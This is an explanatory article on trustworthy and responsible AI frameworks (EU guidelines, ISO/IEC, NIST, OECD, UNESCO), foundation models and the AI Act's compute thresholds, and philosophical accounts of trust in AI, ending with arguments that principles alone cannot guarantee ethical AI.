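# Trustworthy AI Frameworks and How Requirements Are Set for Foundation Models

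## What are trustworthy AI, responsible AI and foundation models?

Governments, standards bodies and companies use the term "trustworthy AI" for artificial intelligence that meets the expectations of the people who depend on it, in a way that someone can check. Since 2019 they have tried to turn that idea into requirements. Most of the early requirements suited conventional AI, meaning a system built and tested for one stated task, such as scoring credit applicants. They apply less easily to foundation models, because one model can underlie a chatbot, a translation service and a tool that summarises medical records, and the company that trained it may not have helped build any of them.

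### Three definitions of trustworthiness

The European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 and asked it for ethics guidelines and policy recommendations, according to Smuha's *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The guidelines came out in April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and spells out this definition in seven more detailed requirements, from human oversight to accountability. Robustness is both technical and social, because a system can cause harm that nobody intended.

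A second definition comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write most international technical standards. Their vocabulary *Trustworthiness* (ISO/IEC TS 5723, 2022) defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Stakeholders are the people and organisations with an interest in the product, and verifiable means that someone can measure a quality or demonstrate it with objective evidence. Which qualities matter depends on the sector, the product and the technology. The vocabulary gives fifteen examples, including accuracy, privacy, safety and usability. Fairness is not among them, though the list is open-ended and covers information technology in general. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues,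 2026) uses this definition as its starting point for evaluating chatbots and AI agents.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works from a list instead. The characteristics in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) are:

- validity and reliability: the system does the job it is meant for, and goes on doing it
- safety: it does not put life, health, property or the environment in danger
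- security and resilience: it resists attacks and copes with unexpected events
- accountability and transparency: people can get information about the system, and someone answers for it
- explainability and interpretability: people can learn how it reached an output and what that output means
- protection of privacy
- fairness, which includes keeping harmful bias in check

NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, and accountability and transparency as relevant to all of them. It took several of its definitions, including those of safety and reliability, from the ISO/IEC vocabulary. The characteristics can conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy may make a system less accurate when data are sparse. NIST leaves it to the people involved to resolve such conflicts in context.

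The three definitions overlap a good deal, but they apply differently to a credit-scoring system. A system that breaks data-protection law fails the European test, however accurate it is. Under the ISO/IEC definition, an assessor would first have to decide whose expectations count, the bank's or the applicant's, and then look for evidence that the system meets them. A bank following NIST would weigh seven characteristics and might accept slightly less accuracy for a system whose decisions its staff can explain.

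Construct validity is how well a test measures the property it is named after. A "fairness" test that only counts rude words has little construct validity. Third-party evaluation is testing or auditing by a body independent of the developer.

### Responsible AI

It is useful to distinguish responsible AI, meaning the practices and duties of those who build and use AI, from trustworthiness, which is mainly a property of the systems they build, though many writers treat "responsible AI" and "trustworthy AI" as synonyms. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) ties responsible AI to organisational practice and to the "professional responsibility" of people who design, develop or deploy AI systems. *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski, 2025) similarly associates it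 with accountability and governance. The paper also describes two related concepts, ethical AI, which concerns values such as fairness and justice, and human-centred AI, which concerns usability and human needs.

A hospital practises responsible AI when it trains its staff, records complaints and puts a named person in charge of switching off a faulty system. The system itself may still be untrustworthy, for example if it gives patients incorrect information. Responsible and trustworthy AI overlap in one respect, because ISO/IEC allow that an organisation can also be trustworthy.

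### How a foundation model works

A foundation model is a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. It is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them.

Developers set most of those numbers during pretraining. For a language model, the computer takes a passage of text, hides a word or cuts the passage short, and has the model predict what is missing. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely, and repeats this a huge number of times. Nobody has to label the examples, because the text already contains the answers. Researchers call this self-supervised learning, and it lets developers train on so much data. The model also learns a good deal of grammar, fact and style that nobody programmed into it.

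The next step is to adapt the model. One method is fine-tuning, which continues the training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, such as clinical notes. Another is to give the model a written instruction, called a prompt, without changing its parameters. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues point out in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* that GPT-3 could take on new tasks from a prompt, although its developers had neither trained it specifically to do so nor anticipated the ability.

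To turn an adapted model into an AI system that people can use, a company adds an interface and usually much more, such as filters for abusive language, rules about permitted answers, and a connection to documents against which the system can check its output. Bommasani and colleagues describe the full process in five stages (data creation, data curation, training, adaptation, and deployment) and stress that the model is only one component of the deployed system. A model capable of producing toxic text might be tolerable in a system with suitable precautions. But every product built on a model can inherit its defects, and can also benefit when the developer improves the model.

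AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, fit the same scheme. The European Commission notes that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system because it usually has some form of interface.

### Where the name came from

The term "foundation model" dates from August 2021, when Stanford University launched its Center for Research on Foundation Models and Bommasani and colleagues, more than 100 people in all, published their report. They rejected "language model" as too narrow, since developers were applying the same methods to images, proteins and molecules, and "general-purpose model" because it didn't convey that these models are unfinished and need adaptation. *Reflections on Foundation Models* (Bommasani and Liang, 2021) describes weeks of debate and a tournament between candidate names, including "polymodel" and "pluripotent model".

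Tech Brew's *At Stanford’s “foundation models” workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021) reports that some critics at the center's first workshop thought the name "foundation models" gave large language models a clean slate or too much credit. Bommasani and Liang accepted that a new name might obscure earlier criticism of language models, but replied that a foundation can be shaky and that calling a model a foundation makes its faults matter more.

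### The legal term, and how to measure a model

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, regulates "general-purpose AI models", a name close to the one Stanford had rejected. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, such a model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different systems. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping before they reach the market.

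This legal category covers most, but not all, foundation models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb based on what a model can generate (language, or images or video from text) and how much computation was used to train it. A model trained only on protein sequences can be a foundation model in Stanford's sense but would normally not meet the first criterion.

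The second part needs a unit. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on the kind of number computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total count of such steps, as distinct from a chip's speed, which engineers give in FLOP per second. For many large language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. The six arises because each token costs roughly two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the computer works out how to adjust the parameters. One of the European Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

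6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. For example, training an image model for 200,000 chip-hours, on chips running at half their peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second, takes about 10²³ FLOP.

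The European Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model is 10²³ FLOP. At 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times more, the law presumes that a model is among the most advanced and so carries systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. Both thresholds use compute as a proxy for what a model can do. Compute is easy to estimate in advance, but the Commission concedes that it is an imperfect guide.

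### From developer to hospital

For example, if a company trains a language model with 10²⁴ FLOP and offers it for download in the EU under its own name, the company is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, even if the download is free.

A second firm fine-tunes the model on medical text, using 10²¹ FLOP. This makes it a downstream modifier, meaning a firm that changes another developer's model. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it would become the provider of a new model only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, and this one used a thousandth. The firm then adds a chat window and safety filters and sells the result as a chatbot that explains discharge instructions to patients. It is now the provider of an AI system. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that most companies that build on other people's models are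 in this position, responsible for the system but not for the model inside it.

A hospital that buys the chatbot and puts it on its website is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. These labels depend on what an organisation does, so one organisation can have several. If the hospital had commissioned the chatbot and put it into service under its own name, it would also be the system's provider.

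The firm sets the chatbot's intended purpose by stating in its sales material and instructions what the chatbot is for. If the hospital used it to decide which emergency patients to see first, the hospital would be going beyond that purpose. Much of product-safety law depends on intended purpose, and some purposes, such as hiring and credit, can make a product a high-risk system, which carries the Act's strictest duties for systems. The company at the top of the chain had no comparable purpose to state, because it trained a model that could explain discharge instructions, write advertising copy and do many other things.

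### Kinds of instrument

The documents that set requirements for all these parties differ most in what happens to an organisation that ignores them.

| Instrument | What it contains | If an organisation ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | A value or aim, such as fairness | It may face criticism |
| Risk management framework | A procedure for finding, measuring and reducing risks, which leaves the acceptable level to the organisation | Nothing, unless a contract or law requires the framework |
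| Technical standard | Agreed vocabulary, specifications or procedures | It loses any certificate or legal advantage that comes with the standard |
| Voluntary commitment | A company's public promise | Its reputation may suffer |
| Code of practice | Measures that a provider can follow to show that it meets legal duties | The duties remain, and it must show compliance some other way |
| Law | Binding duties | It risks investigation, fines or the loss of its market |

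The expert group's 2019 guidelines belong in the first row. They are not binding, and cep's *Ethics Guidelines for AI* notes that they address everyone from developers to end-users. NIST's framework belongs in the second row. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI, is an example of the third.

Some voluntary documents gain legal force because they are tied to a law. Those who follow a harmonised standard, which is a type of European technical standard, are presumed to comply with the law once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has a looser legal effect. A provider may decline to follow it, but must then argue that its own methods are adequate, and the European Commission assesses the argument. The duties in the Act itself are mandatory. The duties for providers of general-purpose models began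 to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine those providers took effect a year later.

### Who the institutions are

- The European Commission proposes EU laws and, through its AI Office, supervises providers of general-purpose models.
- The Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what the AI Act means.
- The High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote the 2019 guidelines and, in 2020, a self-assessment checklist to go with them.
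- CEN and CENELEC are the European standards bodies that draft harmonised standards for the AI Act.
- ISO and IEC bring together national standards bodies from around the world, and their standards are voluntary.
- NIST is the US government's standards and measurement institute and publishes the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now revising.
- The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a set of AI principles in 2019.
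- The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, whose foreign ministers agreed in May 2019 to examine a legal framework for AI, as Ó Fathaigh reported in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019).
- UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021.
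- Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models studies the technology and its effects on society.

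## What would justify trusting an AI system?

Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers have given different answers to what would give someone good reason to trust a particular AI system, and their answers call for different kinds of evidence. Some philosophers reject the question because they think nobody can trust a machine at all.

### Trust and reliance

Someone who relies on a lift may feel disappointed if it breaks down, but it would be odd for them to feel betrayed. Betrayal makes sense when a friend gives away a secret, because the friend knew that someone was counting on them. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) traces this distinction to philosophers including Annette Baier, who wrote in 1986 that trust can be betrayed and not just disappointed. A decade later, the philosopher Jones concluded that trust is not an attitude people can take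 towards machinery.

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies the distinction to AI by comparing three accounts of trust. All three involve confidence in the other party, belief in their competence, and vulnerability to their actions. The rational account adds nothing further, so trusting someone amounts to predicting that they will do what they are trusted to do. The affective account adds that they act out of goodwill, and the normative account adds that they have a commitment and deserve blame if they break it.

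AI can satisfy the rational account, but Ryan thinks this account describes only reliance. For example, a sexist employer might treat female staff well for fear of legal penalties. The staff can predict the good treatment but still have no reason to trust the employer. An AI system fails the other two accounts because it has no feelings for its users and cannot bear moral responsibility. On this view, "trustworthy AI" is a category mistake because AI is not the sort of thing that can be trustworthy.

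The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that wrote the EU's 2019 guidelines, also concluded that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* quotes him calling the group's guiding idea "conceptual nonsense" for this reason. He also worried that robust AI would make a company or government with bad intentions better at behaving unethically.

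Ryan's practical worry is that talk of trusting AI could make it easier for manufacturers to escape blame, for example if a self-driving car crashes because of a software fault and people say the car betrayed their trust. Freiman reports a related argument by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson that complexity doesn't excuse software companies from accountability. Institutions are also complex and autonomous, but they keep records and answer for what they do.

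Defenders of the term reply that people use the word "trust" more broadly than this. *Trustworthy AI*, a 2024 response to critics, points out that people ordinarily say they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old one that has not passed a safety test in years. A theory that implies they are all mistaken needs to explain why. *Trust in Medical AI* (2025) separates trust between humans from trust between humans and AI, and finds that both involve reliance, ethical principles and vulnerability. *Keep Trusting* also defends the term, but acknowledges that there is no consensus on what makes an AI system trustworthy. If "trustworthy" means roughly "worth relying on, given good evidence", it comes close to the ISO/IEC definition, which does not mention goodwill.

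The philosophers Simion and Kelp argue that a machine can be trustworthy in more than this thin sense. *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) explains that, on their account, a system's functions come from its designers' intentions or from a history of successful performance. Those functions give the system obligations, and it is trustworthy if it is strongly disposed to meet them. A tumour detector ought to find tumours in roughly the sense that a heart ought to pump blood. Goodwill can add to trustworthiness, but Simion and Kelp do not require it.

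Another reply is that trusting a technology really means trusting the people responsible for it. Someone who crosses a bridge without worrying trusts its builders and maintenance crew. Ryan accepts this and gives the example of eBay, whose users rely on its website and algorithms but can trust the company.

Much of this dispute is about terminology. Ryan prefers the term "reliable AI", but adopting it would not change the tests a credit-scoring system should pass. The objection matters more for responsibility, because even excellent test results do not establish who will be accountable when the system fails.

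### Trust as a contract

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, offer an account that someone could test by experiment. By a contract they mean any behaviour that a user expects of a model, whether or not anyone has written it down. The contract might be that the model is accurate, for example, or that it does not discriminate by race. They suggest the seven requirements in the EU guidelines as a source of useful contracts. Their main definitions are:

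- A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is able to keep it.
- A person trusts the model with respect to the contract if they believe that it is able to keep it, and accept the risk that it will not.
- The trust is warranted if the model's ability causes it, so that changing the ability could change the trust.

Two hypothetical loan officers use the same credit-scoring model, under a contract that at least 90% of its repayment predictions are correct. The first officer compares the predictions with repayment records every few months. The second likes the polished interface and never checks. An engineer then secretly makes the model worse, so that only 70% of its predictions are correct. The first officer loses confidence as the bad results come in, which shows that this officer's trust was warranted. The second notices nothing and goes on trusting the model. That trust was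 unwarranted all along, even while the model worked well and the trust did no harm.

Jacovi and colleagues cite a study in which an interface made doctors more confident in a tool without making them significantly more accurate. They propose measuring people's trust in a model, making the model better or worse, and then measuring their trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. They admit that such methods are underdeveloped. They also warn that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task is not useful, because trust requires something to be at risk.

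Distrust can be warranted too, and can make a flawed system useful. A model might be right about 90% of salaried loan applicants but only 10% of self-employed ones. If the groups are the same size, its overall accuracy is 50%, no better than a coin toss. A loan officer who knows the pattern can still use the model for salaried applicants. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) argues that developers should aim for calibrated trust, avoiding both unwarranted trust and unwarranted distrust. It acknowledges that its model of trust may be too simple for real human relationships.

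Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from seeing that a model's reasoning makes sense. Extrinsic trust comes from its behaviour, for instance in tests or in daily use. A good test is one that a model can pass only if it can keep the contract, meaning what it is trusted to do. This standard is hard to meet because test cases may differ from the cases the model handles later, and some contracts are hard to quantify. Fairness, for example, has several mathematical measures, and no model can satisfy all of them.

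Jacovi and colleagues treat trust in a developer as trust between people and leave it outside their theory, a gap that Ryan would notice. They also ask developers to state their contracts explicitly, which is harder for a foundation model than for a credit-scoring model because a foundation model's developer cannot foresee everything that users will expect of it.

### A profile of contracts

Real systems have to satisfy many contracts at once. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) calls the full set a system's trustworthiness profile. A profile might require accuracy above 90%, a false-positive rate of at most 7.5% in every demographic group, and 99.9% uptime over any 30 days.

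The profile says what the system has to do, and a separate score, τ(t), says how well it is doing at time t. In Ferrario's simplest example, where accuracy is the only contract, the score is:

- τ(t) = 1 if accuracy is at least 0.9
- τ(t) = 0.5 if accuracy is at least 0.7 but below 0.9
- τ(t) = 0 if accuracy is below 0.7

Ferrario uses profiles and scores to answer the philosophical question of when two AI systems count as the same system. They do at a given time only if they have the same function, profile and score. Suppose two hospitals buy copies of a tool that finds small fractures in X-rays. One retrains its copy often, on varied and carefully chosen data, and the other does so rarely and without proper checks. After a while the copies' scores differ, so the hospitals no longer have the same system.

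A system can also change because its contracts do. Ferrario imagines a company that takes a chatbot into a second country, where it fine-tunes the language model, adds content moderation and introduces a new contract on user safety. The chief executive calls it another version of the same product, but under Ferrario's criteria it is a different system. Whether or not one accepts those criteria, test evidence about an AI system can go out of date when someone retrains it, adapts it or keeps using it while the world changes.

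However, a single score can hide differences between systems. In another of Ferrario's examples, two parcel-sorting robots count as identical because their overall scores match, although one may be safer and the other more accurate, which would matter to a warehouse worker. Ferrario also acknowledges that there is no universal standard for writing contracts and leaves the choice of score to the society or organisation concerned.

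Turning legal principles into contracts is also difficult. In *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms*, Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum (2025) argue that developers have trouble connecting the law's requirements to technical choices. They propose a shared vocabulary that would link each component of a system to the principles it helps or harms. For instance, a recommendation engine might make a system more consistent but also more biased if it keeps suggesting whatever is already popular. They intend the vocabulary to aid assessment and warn against treating it as a stamp of approval.

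### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

A loan officer can decide whether to trust a model, but the applicant often has no such choice. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) consider people in the applicant's position, in particular citizens who deal with public bodies that use AI. They argue that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk.

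The proposal's wording supports them. It banned practices with "unacceptable" risks, required the remaining risks of high-risk systems to be "acceptable", and relied on an assessment before sale to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness". Laux and colleagues object that this classifies systems as either trustworthy or untrustworthy at a single moment. In their view, trustworthiness depends on controls, communication and accountability that continue after the sale, and it concerns the institution that uses the system as much as the technology.

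The easiest way to assess their argument is to ask who accepts the risk, and on whose behalf. For example, a city might use software to choose which benefit claims to investigate for fraud, and the software might wrongly flag two in every hundred honest claimants. Under the proposal, the developer would usually have judged whether that error rate was acceptable, and for many high-risk systems could have done so without an outside auditor. The developer profits from the sale and the city saves staff time, while the flagged claimants face investigation and cannot go elsewhere for their benefits. The developer accepts this risk on the claimants' behalf, though nobody has asked them. The proposal defined roles for providers, users and public authorities, but none for people subject to a system's decisions.

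Outside assessors would not fully solve the problem. The proposed EU AI Act let developers choose and pay the "notified bodies" that check high-risk systems, which gives those bodies a reason to please the developers. The final Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems, but only after others have decided how much risk is acceptable.

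*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* (2024) reads the final Act more favourably. Most people cannot inspect an AI system, so they need shortcuts such as the CE marking, which shows that a high-risk product conforms to EU rules. Regulators oversee the certification behind the marking. This is a fair point, and Laux and colleagues agree that the public needs trustworthy intermediaries. Any regulator also has to decide how much risk to allow, so the criticism from Laux and colleagues is strongest where the seller makes that decision and the people exposed to the risk have little say.

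They have weaker evidence for doubting that the Act will make the public trust AI. Their literature search found 541 papers, but only nine empirical studies met all their criteria, and none of those had participants from the EU. The results also varied by task. Japanese respondents, for example, trusted government chatbots less for parental support than for questions about sorting waste. People may also feel reassured to hear that a human is involved in a decision, even if that human has little influence on it, and Jacovi and colleagues would call that trust unwarranted. In any case, *Beyond trustworthy AI* points out that the Act promotes trustworthy AI without setting an explicit goal for human trust.

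### From trust to verifiable claims

The hospital in the earlier example would need to meet different requirements under each of these accounts before putting its discharge chatbot online. Jacovi and colleagues would require evidence about the system, such as tests on the hospital's own discharge letters, repeated after each update. Ryan would have the hospital examine the firm that sells the chatbot, including its record and its willingness to accept responsibility for mistakes. Laux and colleagues would also require a legitimate way to decide how many errors are tolerable, with patients taking part. Passing every test would not guarantee that the other two requirements were met.

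In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues propose a way to produce the first two kinds of evidence. They begin by objecting that ethical principles do not bind the companies that adopt them, and that outsiders can rarely tell whether a company is following them. Airline passengers, they observe, trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, not because of the manufacturer's publicity about safety.

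They propose that developers make verifiable claims, meaning statements that could turn out to be false and that people can check against evidence and arguments. "Our chatbot is safe" is too vague, but "In 1,000 test conversations, the chatbot gave the wrong dose fewer than five times" qualifies if someone outside the company can examine the conversations. The evidence doesn't have to settle whether the claim is true, but it does have to make the claim more or less likely.

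Brundage and colleagues make ten recommendations for producing such evidence:

- Four concern institutions. They recommend research into third-party auditing, "red team" exercises in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, rewards for outsiders who report bias or safety flaws, and more sharing of information about AI incidents.
- Three concern software. They recommend records that let investigators trace how a system was built and used, research into how models reach their outputs, and better tools for protecting privacy during machine learning.
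- Three concern hardware. They recommend secure chips, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and public funding for academics' computing, so that researchers can check what companies say.

A company may have good reasons to keep its data and code secret, but it can give an independent auditor confidential access and let the auditor report whether its claims are true. Someone has to pay for the audit, and the auditor needs strong reasons to be honest. Laux and colleagues found the same difficulty with notified bodies.

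Brundage and colleagues do not think verifiable claims are enough. Some important claims are impossible to verify, and a developer's trustworthiness also depends on its values, on whether it consults the people its systems affect, and on what those people can do if something goes wrong. For example, the chatbot's developer could prove its claim about wrong doses without asking patients whether five in a thousand is too many. Brundage and colleagues are also unsure which claims are most important to check.

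## Which principles do the main frameworks share, and where do they fall short?

Lists of the qualities that matter in an AI system help people decide which claims about it to check. The lists from the EU, the OECD, UNESCO and NIST share most of their headings, such as transparency and safety. They differ more on what those headings require, and none gives a general rule for choosing between principles that conflict.

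### The EU's seven requirements

The EU's expert group published a draft of its guidelines in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments. The final version starts from four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means roughly that people can get an explanation of what a system does. The group then set out seven requirements, which the European Commission summarises along these lines:

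- human agency and oversight: the system helps people make informed decisions, and people can supervise it
- technical robustness and safety: it resists attacks, gives accurate and reproducible results, and has a fallback plan
- privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data, controls access to it and looks after its quality
- transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are, and someone can trace and explain its decisions
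- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities, and the organisation involves those it affects
- societal and environmental well-being: it benefits everyone, including future generations, and is sustainable
- accountability: auditors can examine the algorithms, data and design, and people can obtain redress

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) turns these requirements into questions that an organisation answers about its own system. A hospital with a discharge chatbot would consider whether patients might mistake it for a person or rely on it too much, whether the staff who oversee it have had specific training, and whether there is a "stop button" or some other safe way to halt an operation. The group recommends assessing the system's effects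 on fundamental rights first, and then having managers, lawyers, data scientists and front-line staff work through the list together.

The group tested an earlier version of the list in a pilot that included fifty interviews with companies. Organisations can add or omit questions. Many of the questions are about whether a procedure exists, so the organisation decides how good the procedure has to be. The group does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements.

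The list also suits a hospital better than a foundation model developer. One of its questions is whether the organisation has defined the risks "in each specific use case". The hospital has one use case to consider, while the developer may have thousands and know about only a few.

### The OECD, UNESCO and NIST

The OECD adopted its principles in May 2019, about six weeks after the EU guidelines came out, and describes them as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has five principles:

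- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- upholding the law, human rights and democratic values, which covers both fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

Five further recommendations are for governments, such as investing in research and preparing workers for changes in the labour market. The recommendation as a whole is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best to implement it. Many of the duties are also qualified. For instance, organisations should explain the factors behind a decision "where feasible and useful", and their accountability depends on their role, the context and the state of the art.

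The OECD has revised the text twice, partly because of generative AI. In November 2023 it clarified that its definition of an AI system includes systems that produce content. In May 2024 it added misinformation, environmental sustainability, and the ability to override, repair or shut down a system that behaves badly. It also asked organisations to address uses outside a system's intended purpose, whether deliberate or accidental, and to cooperate with their suppliers and users in managing risks. These additions make the text fit foundation models better than the 2019 version did, since a developer may have no single purpose in mind and may depend on other companies to learn how people use the model.

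UNESCO's 2021 recommendation is based on four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles make these values more concrete. Most resemble the EU's requirements, but UNESCO adds public awareness and literacy, governance that involves many groups, and proportionality.

Under UNESCO's proportionality principle, an organisation has to justify using AI at all. The method should suit a legitimate aim, respect human rights and have a rigorous scientific basis. Our hospital would therefore have to explain why it needs a chatbot rather than a clearer leaflet. UNESCO also opposes any use of AI for mass surveillance or social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour, and says that people should not, as a rule, hand over life-and-death decisions to AI systems.

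The first of NIST's seven characteristics is whether a system works at all. NIST also separates transparency, explainability and interpretability more carefully than the other frameworks do, linking them to "what", "how" and "why". For example, someone refused a loan might learn that a computer scored the application (transparency), how the model combined income and debts (explainability), and why their score was low (interpretability).

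NIST also distinguishes between removing bias and making a system fair. A system without bias is not necessarily fair, since it might give balanced results across ethnic groups and still be unusable for blind people. Bias can come from institutions and society, from unrepresentative data, or from the way people interpret a system's output, without anyone intending to discriminate.

| | EU guidelines | OECD | UNESCO | NIST |
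|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main list | Seven requirements | Five principles | Four values and ten principles | Seven characteristics |
| Accuracy | Part of technical robustness | No separate principle | No separate principle | Part of validity and reliability, the base for the rest |
| Human oversight | Separate requirement | Part of the principle on rights | Separate principle | One way to keep a system safe |
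| Privacy | Separate requirement | Part of the principle on rights | Separate principle | Separate characteristic |
| Environment | Part of societal well-being | Part of the principle on growth and well-being | A value, and part of sustainability | Part of the definition of safety |

All four frameworks cover safety, transparency, fairness, privacy and accountability. Many of their differences come from their purposes. NIST wrote for organisations that manage risks, so most of its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI are qualities that an engineer could try to measure. UNESCO wrote mainly for governments, and its goals include peaceful and interconnected societies, but no laboratory test could show that a chatbot contributes to these. NIST also tells organisations to consider whether AI is an appropriate tool, but does not include this in its seven characteristics.

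### How much agreement is there?

In the best-known count of AI principles, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 sets of ethics guidelines from governments, companies and other organisations, 88% of them released after 2016. They grouped the contents into eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No other principle appeared in more than half. Sustainability appeared in 14 and solidarity in six.

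None of the eleven principles appeared in every document. A follow-up for the Council of Europe (2020) covered 116 documents and again found no principle common to all of them. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld et al., 2020) examined 36 prominent documents, sorted 47 principles into eight themes, and found fairness and non-discrimination in all 36. The results differ partly because the studies sampled different documents, and partly because broad themes are easier to find than narrow ones.

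*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa and colleagues, 2023), the largest of these reviews, identified 17 principles in 200 guidelines. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such reviews and reports that the five most common principles among the 200 guidelines were similar to those in the two earlier counts. It also found a counterpart for each of the EU's seven requirements among the principles that recur most often across the ten reviews. Professional responsibility, another common theme, has no direct counterpart in the EU list.

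These studies show that frameworks use the same words for a wide range of ideas. Jobin and colleagues counted bias, accessibility, the right to challenge a decision and the distribution of AI's benefits under "justice and fairness". A company that promises to reduce bias in its training data and a regulator that demands a right of appeal would both count as supporting the principle, though the company might oppose that right.

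The meaning of transparency also varies. Some documents call for disclosure of source code, others for information about a system's limitations, the laws that apply to it or the money invested in it. Jobin and colleagues found that data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main supporters of audits, whereas companies mostly suggested technical solutions. Companies also referred to discrimination much less often than to fairness or bias.

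Some of the 84 documents come from the same organisation, so they are not 84 independent opinions. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, contributed three annual reports, and the engineering association IEEE contributed two versions of the same document. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU produced 53 of the 84. African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations. Agreement within this sample is therefore weak evidence of agreement across the world.

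The reviews also influence one another. Papademas and colleagues describe a 2024 review by Laine and colleagues that grouped 54 ethical terms from studies of AI auditing into eight principles. For completeness, the review then added sustainability, dignity and solidarity, which none of the studies had explicitly mentioned. The resulting eleven principles are the same as those of Jobin and colleagues. The EU guidelines were among the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed, so a match between the EU's requirements and the results of such reviews is partly circular.

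AI ethics guidelines agree more on principles than on how to check whether anyone follows them. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) compared 22 guidelines and found that accountability, fairness and privacy each appeared in most of them, but only four covered certification of AI products.

### Can principles guarantee good conduct?

Brent Mittelstadt, one of Laux's co-authors, argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that the agreement on principles should not reassure anyone. Many AI principles resemble those of medical ethics, which include doing good, avoiding harm, and respecting autonomy and justice. Mittelstadt's argument is that these work in medicine because of the institutions around them, and that AI development lacks four things:

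- Doctors share the aim of improving their patients' health and have a duty to put patients first. AI developers work for companies whose interests may conflict with those of users.
- Medicine has a long professional history, in which doctors have worked out what good conduct means in particular situations. AI development is younger and draws people from many fields.
- Hospitals have tested ways of putting principles into practice, such as ethics committees. Developers have few comparable methods.
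- A doctor who behaves badly can lose the right to practise. No equivalent body can stop a negligent developer from working on AI.

If a doctor told a newspaper about a patient's illness, other doctors would recognise a breach of confidentiality, and a licensing body could investigate. But the engineers behind a hospital's discharge chatbot might disagree about whose job it was to prevent it from leaking the same information. They might never have met a patient, and those who trained the foundation model might not know that a hospital was using it.

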